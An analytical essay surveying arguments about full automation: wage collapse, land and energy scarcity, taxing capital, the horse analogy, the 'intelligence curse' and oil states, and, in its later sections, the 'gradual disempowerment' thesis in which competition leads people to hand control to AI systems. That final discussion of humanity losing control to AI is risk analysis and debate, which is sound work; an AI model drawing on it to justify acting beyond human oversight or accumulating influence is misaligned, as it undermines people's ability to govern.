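In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people will control the wealth that automation creates and will spend it on human pursuits. A commenter on the post says he conceded that comparative advantage guarantees that people will have work, but not that they will have enough to eat. If so, optimists and pessimists agree on the principle and disagree about how cheap and plentiful the machines will be.

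*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) generalises the ceiling on wages. Once AI can do all the work that growth depends on, nobody earns more than the value of the computing power needed to replace them. A human brain performs perhaps 10^15 to 10^18 operations a second, so 8 billion brains perform at most about 10^28. The economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Human work would then be a tiny fraction of the total, and labour's share of income would approach zero. The title refers to the idea that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but in that future output would barely change.

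Yet in Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce there what they produce now. If they choose to work in the automated economy instead, it must pay them at least as much in total, though some would lose.

This is the best argument against the fear that full automation must impoverish workers, but Restrepo points out that it assumes computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. A real zone would also need fields, fuel and water, and would have to buy them at prices set by the richer economy next door. Restrepo adds that even then the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise, because landowners would receive the higher prices. An Amish family that owned its farm would be richer on paper and could stay, but a family that rented would have to leave.

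The effect of the secretary's low wage also depends on prices. If machines do everything for 50 cents an hour, haircuts and furniture will be cheap too, and $1,000 might buy a good deal more than it does now. People go hungry only if their wages fall while the things they need stay expensive because machines cannot make them cheaper.

### When land is the bottleneck

Barnett's candidates are land and energy. His equation for output is

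Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where L is labour of both kinds, K is capital, W is land, A is the level of technology, and a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker adds to output.

Suppose c is 0.1, so landowners receive a tenth of all income, and AI makes both labour and capital a thousand times larger while land and technology stay the same. Output grows about 500-fold. The wage halves, because each worker has a thousandth as much land to work with. Rents rise about 500-fold, so an hour's wage would buy only a thousandth as much land as before.

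In this equation, better technology raises wages and rents by the same factor, so it cannot help a worker outbid a data centre for a field. It could still help by producing more food on less land or in factories. Barnett expects such progress to keep wages up for many years, perhaps long after AGI arrives, but he thinks it has to end. If productivity grew by only 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

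Before the Industrial Revolution, when wages fell below subsistence, workers died, labour became scarce and wages rose again. Barnett points out that machines would remove this floor under wages, because they can keep working for a return that covers their electricity but would not feed a person.

Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and about 2 in 3 within 100. These are guesses, as he says, not results of the equation, and they cover only wages. He is broadly optimistic about how people will live, because they may have income from investments, welfare or charity, though he accepts that they could lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) go further in *Life after work*, arguing that full automation will probably make most people vastly better off even as their wages collapse. The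 three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But their central point, that a wage is only one source of income, is sound, since pensioners already live without one.

People have starved before because others could pay more for food. Between two and three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that the harvest had been only slightly below average. Wartime spending had raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice, and farm labourers' wages had not kept pace. Other scholars think the shortage of rice was worse than Sen believed. But if he was even partly right, the second half of Moravec's argument can come true within months, while food is still on sale. Bengal's labourers had little land and no savings, and the colonial government was slow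 to send relief.

### What it would cost to prevent

Relief would be much cheaper for a fully automated economy. Suppose that world output reaches $1,000 trillion a year, roughly eight times what it is today, and that capital earns 95 per cent of it. A tax of 1 per cent on that income would raise $9.5 trillion. Shared among 8 billion people, it comes to

$9,500,000,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ $1,190 each,

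which is more than the secretary earns in a year and enough to lift everyone over the $3 line without any work at all.

This calculation assumes that necessities such as food and rent cost what they do now. If competition for land and energy made them ten times as expensive, each person would need $10,950 and the tax would have to be a little over 9 per cent. Many countries already tax company profits at more than twice that rate. If necessities cost 100 times as much, the tax would have to be about 92 per cent, and at some point beyond that, even all the income from capital would not be enough.

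Rising prices could in principle make any tax insufficient, but only after increasing about a hundredfold. A heavy tax would also slow the increase, because machine owners would have less money to bid with and people would have more. Such a tax is hard to impose in practice because capital can move. Moravec noted in 1993 that a community that taxed its robot companies too heavily would drive them away, and Growiec and colleagues expect capital taxes to need international cooperation for the same reason. Land, the scarcest resource in this scenario, is one of the easiest things to tax because it can't move.

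The figures show that a society this rich could afford to feed people who would otherwise starve. But a low rate does not mean that the tax would be paid willingly or forever.

### The horses

People who expect the worst often cite the decline of horses. The American horse population grew from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, according to Economic Forces' *You are not a horse* (2026). By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained on farms. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the total horse population had fallen 70 per cent by 1950 and 85 per cent by 1960. *On comparative advantage and AGI* cites a fall of 90 per cent in Europe since 1890 but of only 40 per cent worldwide.

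Demand for horses rose as canals and railways spread, because horses towed the barges and carried goods to and from the stations. An observer in 1900 could have cited decades of evidence that new machines create jobs for horses. Then the internal combustion engine improved until it could replace them in nearly every task, and the evidence stopped applying. In the model from Growiec and colleagues, ω had changed sign. The long record of new jobs for people after each wave of automation may also stop applying, since it comes entirely from a period when machines could do only some of the work.

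One objection is that horses must also have had a comparative advantage in something, and it did not save them. Tabarrok heard this so often that he wrote a reply, *What About The Horses?* (2025).

The analogy has serious faults, though, as a guide to what would happen to people. Horses owned nothing. If they had owned the farms in 1920, tractors would have made them rich, and they could have lived on the income. They also could not vote for a tax on tractors. Their population fell because farmers wanted fewer horses, so they stopped breeding them and sold many of the old ones for meat, whereas an employer who no longer needs a clerk has no say in whether the clerk has children.

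The cost of living matters too. Tractors replaced horses without making hay, stabling and shoeing much cheaper, whereas AI might lower the price of almost everything people buy. A later note on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* acknowledges that this weakens the comparison, because it is then unclear why wages would fall faster than the cost of staying alive. That would happen only if something essential, such as land, did not get cheaper along with everything else.

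Economic Forces adds a reason to think that human work would keep some value. Nobody wanted a horse-drawn delivery for its own sake, but people may keep wanting human nurses, teachers and musicians. Demand for human work would vanish only if no spending paid for human work at any stage of production. Suppose 85 per cent of spending goes to things made entirely by machines, and people do at least 30 per cent of the work in the rest. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. In an economy of $1,000 trillion, that would be $45 trillion, or about $5,600 for every person alive.

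Both percentages are assumptions, and there are reasons to think they would shrink. Economic Forces reports the economist Philip Trammell's argument that AI will keep inventing new products that compete with human-made ones. Original Coca-Cola once had half of the American soda market and now has less than a fifth, though many people still like it. Governments could reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge or priest, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing. But when they model a government that holds back automation to maximise wage growth, the economy eventually produces only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

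Human musicians, however, can live on ticket sales only if somebody can afford tickets. If a few families own the machines, everyone else's income depends on what those families want to buy, such as live music, much as craftsmen once depended on the gentry. Demand for human work can spread income more widely, but it cannot replace broad ownership, because the money spent on that work must first come from the owners.

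Horse numbers have since risen. *The demographics of the U.S. equine population* (Kilby, 2007) estimated that America had about ten million horses, though some other counts are nearer five million. People keep them mainly because they enjoy riding them. A species can therefore survive after it stops being useful if whoever controls the resources is fond of it, but they decide its numbers and the terms on which it lives.

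### What would have to stay scarce, and who would have to lose

Prices could kill people on a large scale only if something they need stayed scarce however capable machines became, and they also lost both their property and any transfers from people who own some. Even the penniless would survive if food were cheap, and people with money could afford scarce food until its price had risen enormously.

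Energy is not scarce in that sense today. A person needs food worth about 120 watts, so 8 billion people need roughly one terawatt. The world economy uses about 20 terawatts, and about 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the ground. Land is scarcer, because crops capture sunlight very inefficiently and farming already takes up about a third of the world's land. An automated economy could also use up the spare energy quickly. In the AGI simulations by Korinek and Suh, output eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. If energy use kept pace, it would match all the sunlight reaching the ground in about fifty years. Long before then, firms would have strong reasons to use less energy per unit of output or to build in space, as Moravec expected them to, but an early period of abundance still might not last.

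The second condition is harder to meet than it looks, because even a very small claim on the income from capital would be enough to live on. In the $1,000 trillion economy, an equal share of that income would be almost $119,000 a year, so a person with a hundredth of an equal share would be over the poverty line. Billions of people own no shares, but hundreds of millions of families, many of them poor, farm small plots of their own, and that land would become valuable. To keep it, they would need courts and governments to uphold their titles against rich buyers. People who owned nothing would need to be able to secure a payment through their votes.

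Even if most people lost everything, prices alone would not end the species. The owners of the machines could still outbid others for the land, energy and food they needed, and their children would inherit their wealth. Moravec's route leads to extinction only if every human being, including the richest, loses ownership to companies that people own "only nominally", as The Futurist puts it, or to machines that own themselves.

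## Losing political power when the state no longer needs its people

Title deeds and pensions protect people only while a government honours them. One explanation for why governments do so is that they need their people, and full automation would end that need.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made this case in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar view by comparing AI to oil. Their title plays on the "resource curse", the idea that mineral wealth can leave a country worse governed. The argument runs roughly as follows:

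1. States came to serve ordinary people largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. Under full automation, machines do the work and the fighting, and the companies that own them pay the taxes.
3. People who have lost this leverage cannot defend their rights, so the rights erode.
4. Governments also gain a motive to curb those rights, because people who live on public payments will spend their time campaigning for bigger ones.

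### Soldiers, taxpayers and the vote

The historical claim draws heavily on the work of the sociologist Charles Tilly. His *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) argued that European rulers spent centuries looking for money and men to fight their wars. They took some of both by force, but people hid their grain, rioted or ran away, so rulers also had to bargain. They conceded assemblies, courts and eventually pensions in return for taxes and recruits. Tilly thought the rulers of many states that became independent after 1945 had less reason to bargain with the population because they got weapons and money from abroad, and that they often lost power to their own generals.

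Some extensions of the vote fit this account well. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after many men without it had fought in the First World War. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men for Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it was not at war and had no plans to make them soldiers.

Being needed has never been enough to guarantee people rights. Planters in the American South depended completely on enslaved people and gave them no rights. The Khmer Rouge relied on Cambodians to grow rice, yet killed about a fifth of them in under four years. Duvenaud's argument is more careful, because he also claims that freedom and private property turned out to be the best way to produce economic growth. On that view, rulers needed free and educated people, who could take their skills elsewhere or work badly.

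Drago and Laine list two reasons besides incentives why states came to care about people: Enlightenment ideas, and the wealth and technology that let states afford to help the poor. Automation would add to the wealth, but nobody knows how it would affect the ideas. Their argument therefore holds only if incentives were the main reason. They cite the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies were strictly hierarchical and that values changed when industry arrived. But industrial societies became richer and more literate at the same time, so this pattern doesn't show which of the three causes changed their values.

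### What a government would stop needing

Income tax and social security contributions provide about half of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent in 2022, according to Drago and Laine, who expect that share to grow as profits from AI replace wages. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start looking like those of these oil producers, which makes this part of the argument unusually easy to check.

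They also expect public services to suffer. Most parents would still want a human teacher, but a state that earned nothing from educated workers would have less reason to pay for one. This is plausible, though governments also fund hospice care, which brings in no future tax revenue.

Soldiers matter partly because they can refuse orders. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but the coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that persuading commanders and soldiers may be the hardest part of a coup today. A plotter with administrator access to a robot army would not have to persuade them.

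Strikes would achieve nothing once nobody's work mattered, and Duvenaud expects other protests to become easier to stop as well. In early 2022, Canadian lorry drivers blocked the centre of Ottawa for about three weeks over vaccine rules. Duvenaud says nobody will have a big truck in an automated economy. The example supports him less than it seems to, because the government used emergency powers to clear the drivers out even though they had trucks. A federal court later ruled that invoking those powers had been unreasonable, and the judge could have made the same ruling even if nobody in the country had a job.

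### Rivalry between states

A government that no longer needed its people might still choose to look after them. Drago and Laine doubt that it would be free to choose, because states have to compete. They draw on a theory by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that new weapons and tools determine which kinds of society can survive. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate everyone else, but power spread more widely once iron, which was more common, could arm whole armies of foot soldiers. Duvenaud makes a similar argument about Prussia, which began to educate its people in the eighteenth century because armies with muskets needed capable recruits. If robots win wars, power could become concentrated again, and states could lose this reason to educate their people.

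The strength of the pressure would depend on how much a state spends on its people. Suppose, with invented figures, that one state reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year, while its rival spends 1 per cent of its output on its people and grows by 19.8 per cent. If they start out equal, the rival's economy will still be 92 per cent as large as the first state's after fifty years. If the rival instead spends 20 per cent and grows by 16 per cent, its economy will be only 18 per cent as large. Competition therefore threatens a lavish welfare state much more than basic support. Duvenaud also mentions a reply to MacInnes and colleagues that models two rival powers settling into a stable balance in which both keep spending heavily on welfare.

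### Full-time activists

Duvenaud extends the argument to people whose only income is a universal basic income. They can't get richer by working harder or starting a business, so they can only get ahead by persuading the government to pay their group more, and they have all day to do it. A government can tolerate people blocking roads when most of them soon have to return to work. Duvenaud thinks the state would collapse if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had that much spare time and could protest as effectively as people can now. Whichever party was in power would feel forced to restrict them. He compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for food, because whatever one group gets is lost to the others. The total might grow with the economy, but the recipients could do nothing to make it grow faster.

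In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin pointed out a tension between two of Duvenaud's claims, that people will lose their political power and that they will become more troublesome than ever. Duvenaud accepted both, and said governments would crack down because the activists were so effective. His argument holds only while a government still fears its people but already has machines that can control them, and that is when the danger is greatest. Before then, people can still bring a capital to a halt, and the government may find it easier to buy them off. Once robots can clear any street, it has little reason to worry about them.

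Retired people are some evidence against Duvenaud's argument. Many live mainly on public pensions, have plenty of free time and vote in large numbers, and governments have mostly responded by protecting their pensions.

Alaska invests part of its oil revenue in a fund, and since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half because the state was short of money. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore it in full, and Alaskans have argued about its size almost every year since. Duvenaud is right that payments can take over a state's politics, but nobody has taken away Alaskans' right to vote or protest because of this dispute. It probably helps that everyone gets the same sum, so people argue about how much to pay rather than who deserves it. However, most Alaskan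 adults also have jobs, and they live under a federal constitution that the state can't change.

The size of the payments may matter too. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people were the most effective at preventing conflict.

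### The Gulf as a promise and as a warning

Moravec thought the Arab oil monarchies were the best existing guide to life without work. Foreign workers, paid with oil money, did the work that robots would do in an automated economy. Within a generation, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had spread their new wealth widely among their citizens through free health care and education and undemanding government jobs. Most citizens seemed happy "to simply live their lives", and he saw a danger to stability only from poorer neighbours.

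Moravec expected people in the age of robots to protect their incomes by voting. He saw no reason to give robots the vote, and called it one of the very few advantages that humans would keep. But the countries he admired had little voting. Saudi Arabia has never held a national election. Kuwait had the strongest parliament in the Gulf until May 2024, when the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution. Kuwaitis still have free health care and live comfortably, but they have little say in government, which is close to what relative disempowerment would feel like. Duvenaud also gives the example of Saudi Arabia, where the princes' many cousins hold well-paid jobs with little to do and can expect to lose them if they make trouble for the crown prince.

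Drago and Laine see resource states mainly as a warning. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway is their exception, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per person. A commenter on the online forum version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many other ways to show what good institutions can do. The objection is sound, and the Congo is also a poor example because its $24 trillion is still in the ground, so no government has had the chance to live on it.

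### What the studies of oil states found

Comparisons across many countries are more informative, but political scientists disagree about what they show. Ross (2015), reviewing a literature of several hundred studies, sees robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer.

The best-known dissent from the idea of a resource curse is *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011). Earlier studies had mostly compared countries with one another over fairly short periods. Saudi Arabia has more oil and less democracy than Portugal, but the two differ in so many other ways that Saudi Arabia might well have been an absolute monarchy without any oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using records from 1800 onward. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals.

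Andersen and Ross went back to the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They accept that there may have been no curse before the 1970s, but find a pronounced one since about 1980. They argue that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries captured them in the 1970s. Andersen and Ross chose their cut-off date in reply to an unwelcome result, which is a reason for suspicion, but the date matches a real change. Saudi Arabia, for instance, finished buying out the American owners of its oil company in 1980. The result is also what we would expect from the leverage argument, since oil can free a government from depending on its people only if the government gets the money.

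The pattern varies by region. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports that Norway, Canada and Denmark have escaped any curse, and that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. (One of them, Venezuela, has since lost its democracy.)

Even if Ross is right, his finding is about dictatorships that survive, while the fear is mostly about democracies that decay. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press, when it struck oil in 1969. Its example is encouraging for other democracies, but Norwegians still work, and about 70 per cent of their government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so the Norwegian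 state has always needed its people.

Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, asked why some oil-rich rulers are generous and others are not. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource wealth per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. (The contrast is a little unfair, because Oman was exporting oil by the late 1960s and Equatorial Guinea had very little until the 1990s.)

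Their answer is that rulers were generous because they feared being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, a rebel movement threatened to overthrow Oman's monarchy, which began to provide schools and hospitals to win people over. Eibl and Hertog also tested the idea on countries around the world. In oil-rich states that faced an organised movement trying to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in oil-rich states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no comparable effect, perhaps because better schools do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

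This means people can have leverage over a government without working, as long as they can threaten it. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can take back concessions, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt hopeless. Eibl and Hertog expect welfare programmes to last once they exist, partly because cutting them gives opponents something to rally around. But the risk of a backlash would restrain a ruler only while opponents could still do some damage.

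### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Every oil state has still needed people to repair the pipelines, clean the hospitals and guard the palace. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates nearly nine residents in ten are foreigners, and they do most of this work. They cannot vote or form trade unions, and their right to stay usually depends on an employer. The economy needs the citizens' labour much less, yet they get the free health care and the easy jobs.

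Rights in the Gulf come mainly from citizenship rather than usefulness, and foreign workers, the most useful people there, have the fewest. They have little leverage because an employer can send them home and hire someone else. It is therefore more accurate to say that people have leverage when a government would find it hard to replace them or keep them quiet. Full automation would still make everyone replaceable, but rulers may go on favouring replaceable people whom they regard as their own, as they do in the Gulf.

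In other respects, the comparison with oil may understate the danger. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to educate people for other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. Rulers would not have that reason with AI, which could also replace the soldiers and officials that every oil monarchy still relies on.

### Votes, pensioners and helpful machines

People in democracies will still have the vote when automation begins, and they could use it to secure incomes and legal protections before they lose their leverage. Rich democracies also have a good record of survival. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever collapsed, but all of those countries still needed their workers.

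Duvenaud expects voters to be frustrated. He told 80,000 Hours that every politician will promise to keep humans in charge, but none will have a workable way to slow automation, and that governments do not let people vote on matters they consider vital. Nobody held a referendum on building nuclear weapons, for example. He compares the future public to the British monarchy, which kept its crown while Parliament and the press took over the real decisions. The comparison illustrates the loss of power well, but it makes the other consequences seem less frightening, because the royal family still lives in luxury.

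Children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities have rights although they do no paid work, which is some evidence that people can keep their rights without being economically useful. The evidence is limited because these groups have relatives who work, and workers were once children and mostly expect to grow old. In a fully automated economy, nobody would have a working relative to speak up for them. But societies support people who have never worked and never will, so usefulness cannot be the only reason people are protected. The officials of an automated state would also have unemployed parents and children, which may give them a reason to protect people without jobs.

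Duvenaud's main hope is AI that reliably acts in its user's interests. It could warn a citizen that a dull change to electoral law would cost her influence, and help her organise against it with a million others. But he doubts this would be enough, partly because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to act together, as they did before the First World War. He also thinks states may not allow such AI. Almost everyone agrees that AI should not help terrorists build bombs, but a government could extend that restriction to hate speech, and then to organising effective protests, while keeping unrestricted systems for itself.

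China already requires public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", under rules from 2023. Democracies have not gone nearly that far, and people can run some AI models on their own computers, where a government would struggle to police them. But the most powerful systems need large data centres, which are easy to find and regulate. Drago and Laine want engineers to align AI with individual users and spread it widely, so that ordinary people have some power of their own before governments stop needing them.

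### From lost rights to lost lives

The loss of rights would become deadly only if whoever is in charge wanted what people need to survive, or was unwilling to spare it. Duvenaud expects a long and comfortable period first, with cheap goods and luxurious flats, until growth makes land or energy scarce. Others might then see a family on an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same energy could support millions of digital minds they considered more deserving. They might be able to force the family out legally, much as property taxes already push some old people out of houses that have become too big for them.

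Wiblin objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, and that people would surely have secured a share of it by then. Duvenaud asked who would guarantee the agreement. He gave the example of a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city, which might be safe if one government ruled the city and decided to protect the forest. Without such a government, whoever lives next to the trees always gains by clearing a few more. He admitted that this was one of the fuzzier parts of his account, and that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not keep a small income for ever.

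Extinction would also require the rulers to die. Like the ruthless elite in Kaczynski's manifesto, they could outlive everyone else unless they lost control of their machines, either in a revolt or gradually, as human leaders became figureheads.

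## Losing control without anyone deciding to give it up

Human leaders could become figureheads without anyone deposing them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies could lose control like this, through steps that each seemed sensible to whoever took them. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
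2. People keep these systems on their side explicitly, through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, by being needed.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
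5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of human influence in one makes the losses in the others worse.
6. If they all drift together, people could end up disempowered, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument relies heavily on the third claim, because people who lose their jobs can still vote. But explicit influence such as voting depends on implicit influence, since a fully automated government could ignore an election without needing anyone's cooperation. Voters would also find it harder to judge a government if machines drafted its laws and ran its departments.

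Two earlier essays illustrate the fourth claim. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people much better at getting whatever they can measure. A police force might use it to reduce reported crimes, for example, without reducing actual crime. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), published on Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander mentioned a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where computers could profit from the time price signals take to cross the ocean, but he could not say which human need the plan would serve.

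In this account, competition is enough to remove people, even if nobody wants them out of the way. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz adds a seventh claim that he thinks the paper should have stated, which is that owners will increasingly set up AI systems to act without consulting them because checking in wastes time.

### One firm, its regulator and the public

Alexander's essay follows a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots, and the chief executive with a program that runs the business better. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually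 the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Every change was good for profits, and the company may be growing faster than ever, but it no longer makes anything for the mother and her child.

Competition between countries could weaken regulators' attempts to step in. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a "production web" of companies that trade with one another and need nothing from anyone else. In one version of the story, officials cannot work out how the companies produce so much so cheaply, so they demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries relax theirs too or fall behind. The agency that oversees the battery company would be under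 the same pressure to relax its rules, and it would probably also need AI to read the reports because AI had written them.

The public could still object, but Critch's companies sell people wonderful things at very low prices, which makes it hard to persuade a court that they have harmed anyone. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend some of that profit making replacement popular. The battery company could pay for advertising, favourable research and lobbyists, and AI would make all of these cheaper and more persuasive. If opinion shifted, politicians who favoured strict rules would lose votes, the agency would lose powers, and the company could replace its last human managers sooner than it had planned.

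Every link in this loop has precedents. Companies lobby, countries undercut one another's rules, and advertising works. But a loop can feed itself without running away. Suppose, with invented figures, that automation costs people 1 unit of influence over the economy. Each unit they lose there costs them 0.8 units of influence over the government, each of those costs 0.8 units of public support for human control, and each of those costs another 0.8 units in the economy. One trip round the loop turns a loss of 1 into a further loss of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and all the trips together add up to

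1 + 0.512 + 0.512² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.512) ≈ 2.05.

The original loss roughly doubles and then stops growing. With 1.1 in place of 0.8, each trip would add a third more than the one before, until people had no influence left. If automation made the public angry instead of complacent, one of the three numbers would be negative. If that number were −0.8, the total loss would be 1 ÷ 1.512, or about 0.66 of the original, so people would win back about a third of what they had lost.

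Kulveit and colleagues offer no such figures, which seem hard for anyone to measure yet. They make a good case that the links exist and that several of them would reduce human influence. Whether people lose a little influence or all of it depends on how strong the links are and whether any of them reverses.

### Culture that no longer needs people

The paper treats culture as a system in its own right, alongside the economy and the state. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson, who is otherwise critical of the paper, calls its account of culture one of its best ideas. Beliefs and customs spread when people copy them, and until now a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. The Shakers, an American sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and now have two or three. Machines could produce and spread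 songs, arguments and ideologies without needing anyone to stay alive and work. A doctrine could then be terrible for people without weakening the economy that spread it.

People might also side with the machines out of affection. *Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not even speak. Somebody who has confided in an AI companion since childhood may well think that it deserves legal rights, including the right to own property. If they had that right, machines could legally gain a share of the economy at human expense. When Kulveit and colleagues discussed their paper on the forum LessWrong, one critic listed conditions that would keep people in charge. A co-author replied that the condition about AI rights was the most important and would probably be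 the first to fail.

Davidson doubts that culture would drift so far, because people will still choose which songs to listen to even if machines make most of them, and people have a strong instinct not to die. Those who let AI exploit them will visibly do badly, while others flourish and attract imitators. Smoking is an encouraging example, since the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42 per cent in 1965 to about 12 per cent in 2022. But that change took more than half a century, and it required scientists to establish the harm and governments to tax and restrict an industry that denied it. A similar change would be harder for people who got their science and politics from the AI industry's own machines. Davidson does not claim to have ruled out such a drift.

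### Whether loyal machines would be enough

The most disputed claim in Kulveit and colleagues' paper is that AI alignment, or making each system do what its designers intend, is "not sufficient" to solve the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected on the LessWrong thread that people with wise and honest machines could ask them where a new way of running a company or a country would lead. If the answer was that humans would lose all their power, he argued, people would choose something else.

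An invented example shows why good advice might not help. Two shipping companies each have to decide whether to keep people in charge of important decisions. If both keep people in charge, each earns 10. If only one hands everything to machines, it earns 12 and its rival earns 4. If both hand everything over, they undercut each other and earn 6 each, and both sets of owners lose track of what their company is doing. An honest adviser has to tell each owner that the company will earn more by handing over whatever the rival does: 12 instead of 10 if the rival keeps people in charge, and 6 instead of 4 if it doesn't. Both owners follow this advice, and each company earns 6 when it could have earned 10 if both had kept people in charge.

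A really good adviser would not leave it there. It would suggest a deal, and because the companies compete year after year, each could punish the other for breaking it. Suppose an owner values next year's profit at a fraction d of this year's, and knows that if she cheats, her rival will hand over to machines for good. Keeping the deal pays if

10 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 12 + 6d ÷ (1 − d),

which works out as d ≥ 1/3. Any company that plans more than a year or two ahead would meet that condition easily. Davidson thinks that the real situation is much like this. Only a few countries and a few companies lead in AI, governments can hold companies to an agreement, and AI itself could help with the bargaining.

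The deal becomes much harder to keep if there are hundreds of companies, if one year of cheating can bankrupt a rival, or if nobody can tell whether the manager who approves the machine's decisions has read them. Davidson also describes a difficulty between countries. Before trusting a foreign AI system's promise, a government would want its own system to inspect that system's code and training data. The other country would refuse, because it has no reason to trust the inspecting system either.

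Kulveit and colleagues accepted that the paper had not directly addressed Greenblatt's objection. They replied that the outcome depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is easy, things may turn out fine, but if it is hard, people may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". This is a much weaker claim than the paper's general statement about alignment. It leaves open a question about bargaining, and we would learn more about it from a few experiments with AI negotiators than from further argument.

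Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, pointed out that some problems can be solved only if nearly everyone is sensible. If half the relevant officials let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a race and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race goes on. An AI that simply does what its user wants won't make foolish users sensible, because those who would rather not hear that their plans are dangerous can have one that doesn't mention it. Keeping one's own share of the world's wealth is easier, because a person can take her AI's advice and invest well whatever her neighbours do.

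Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that the machines might be loyal to institutions rather than to the people in them. Companies and governments build and run most AI systems, and even a prime minister often serves the institution she leads more than she directs it. A machine that was perfectly loyal to a ministry might therefore help it grow at everybody's expense, including the minister's. Greenblatt answered that shareholders, directors and officials watch closely for signs that they are about to lose power, and that selfishness alone should be enough for some of them to keep it.

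### Everyone, or everyone but a few?

Greenblatt's answer leads to probably the best objection to the thesis: most people would gradually lose power, but to other people. Davidson argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to their owners, who are human. The few dozen people running the leading governments and AI companies would have honest machines to warn them, and it is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost everything. Davidson thinks there are coherent stories in which every human loses power even though alignment has succeeded, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

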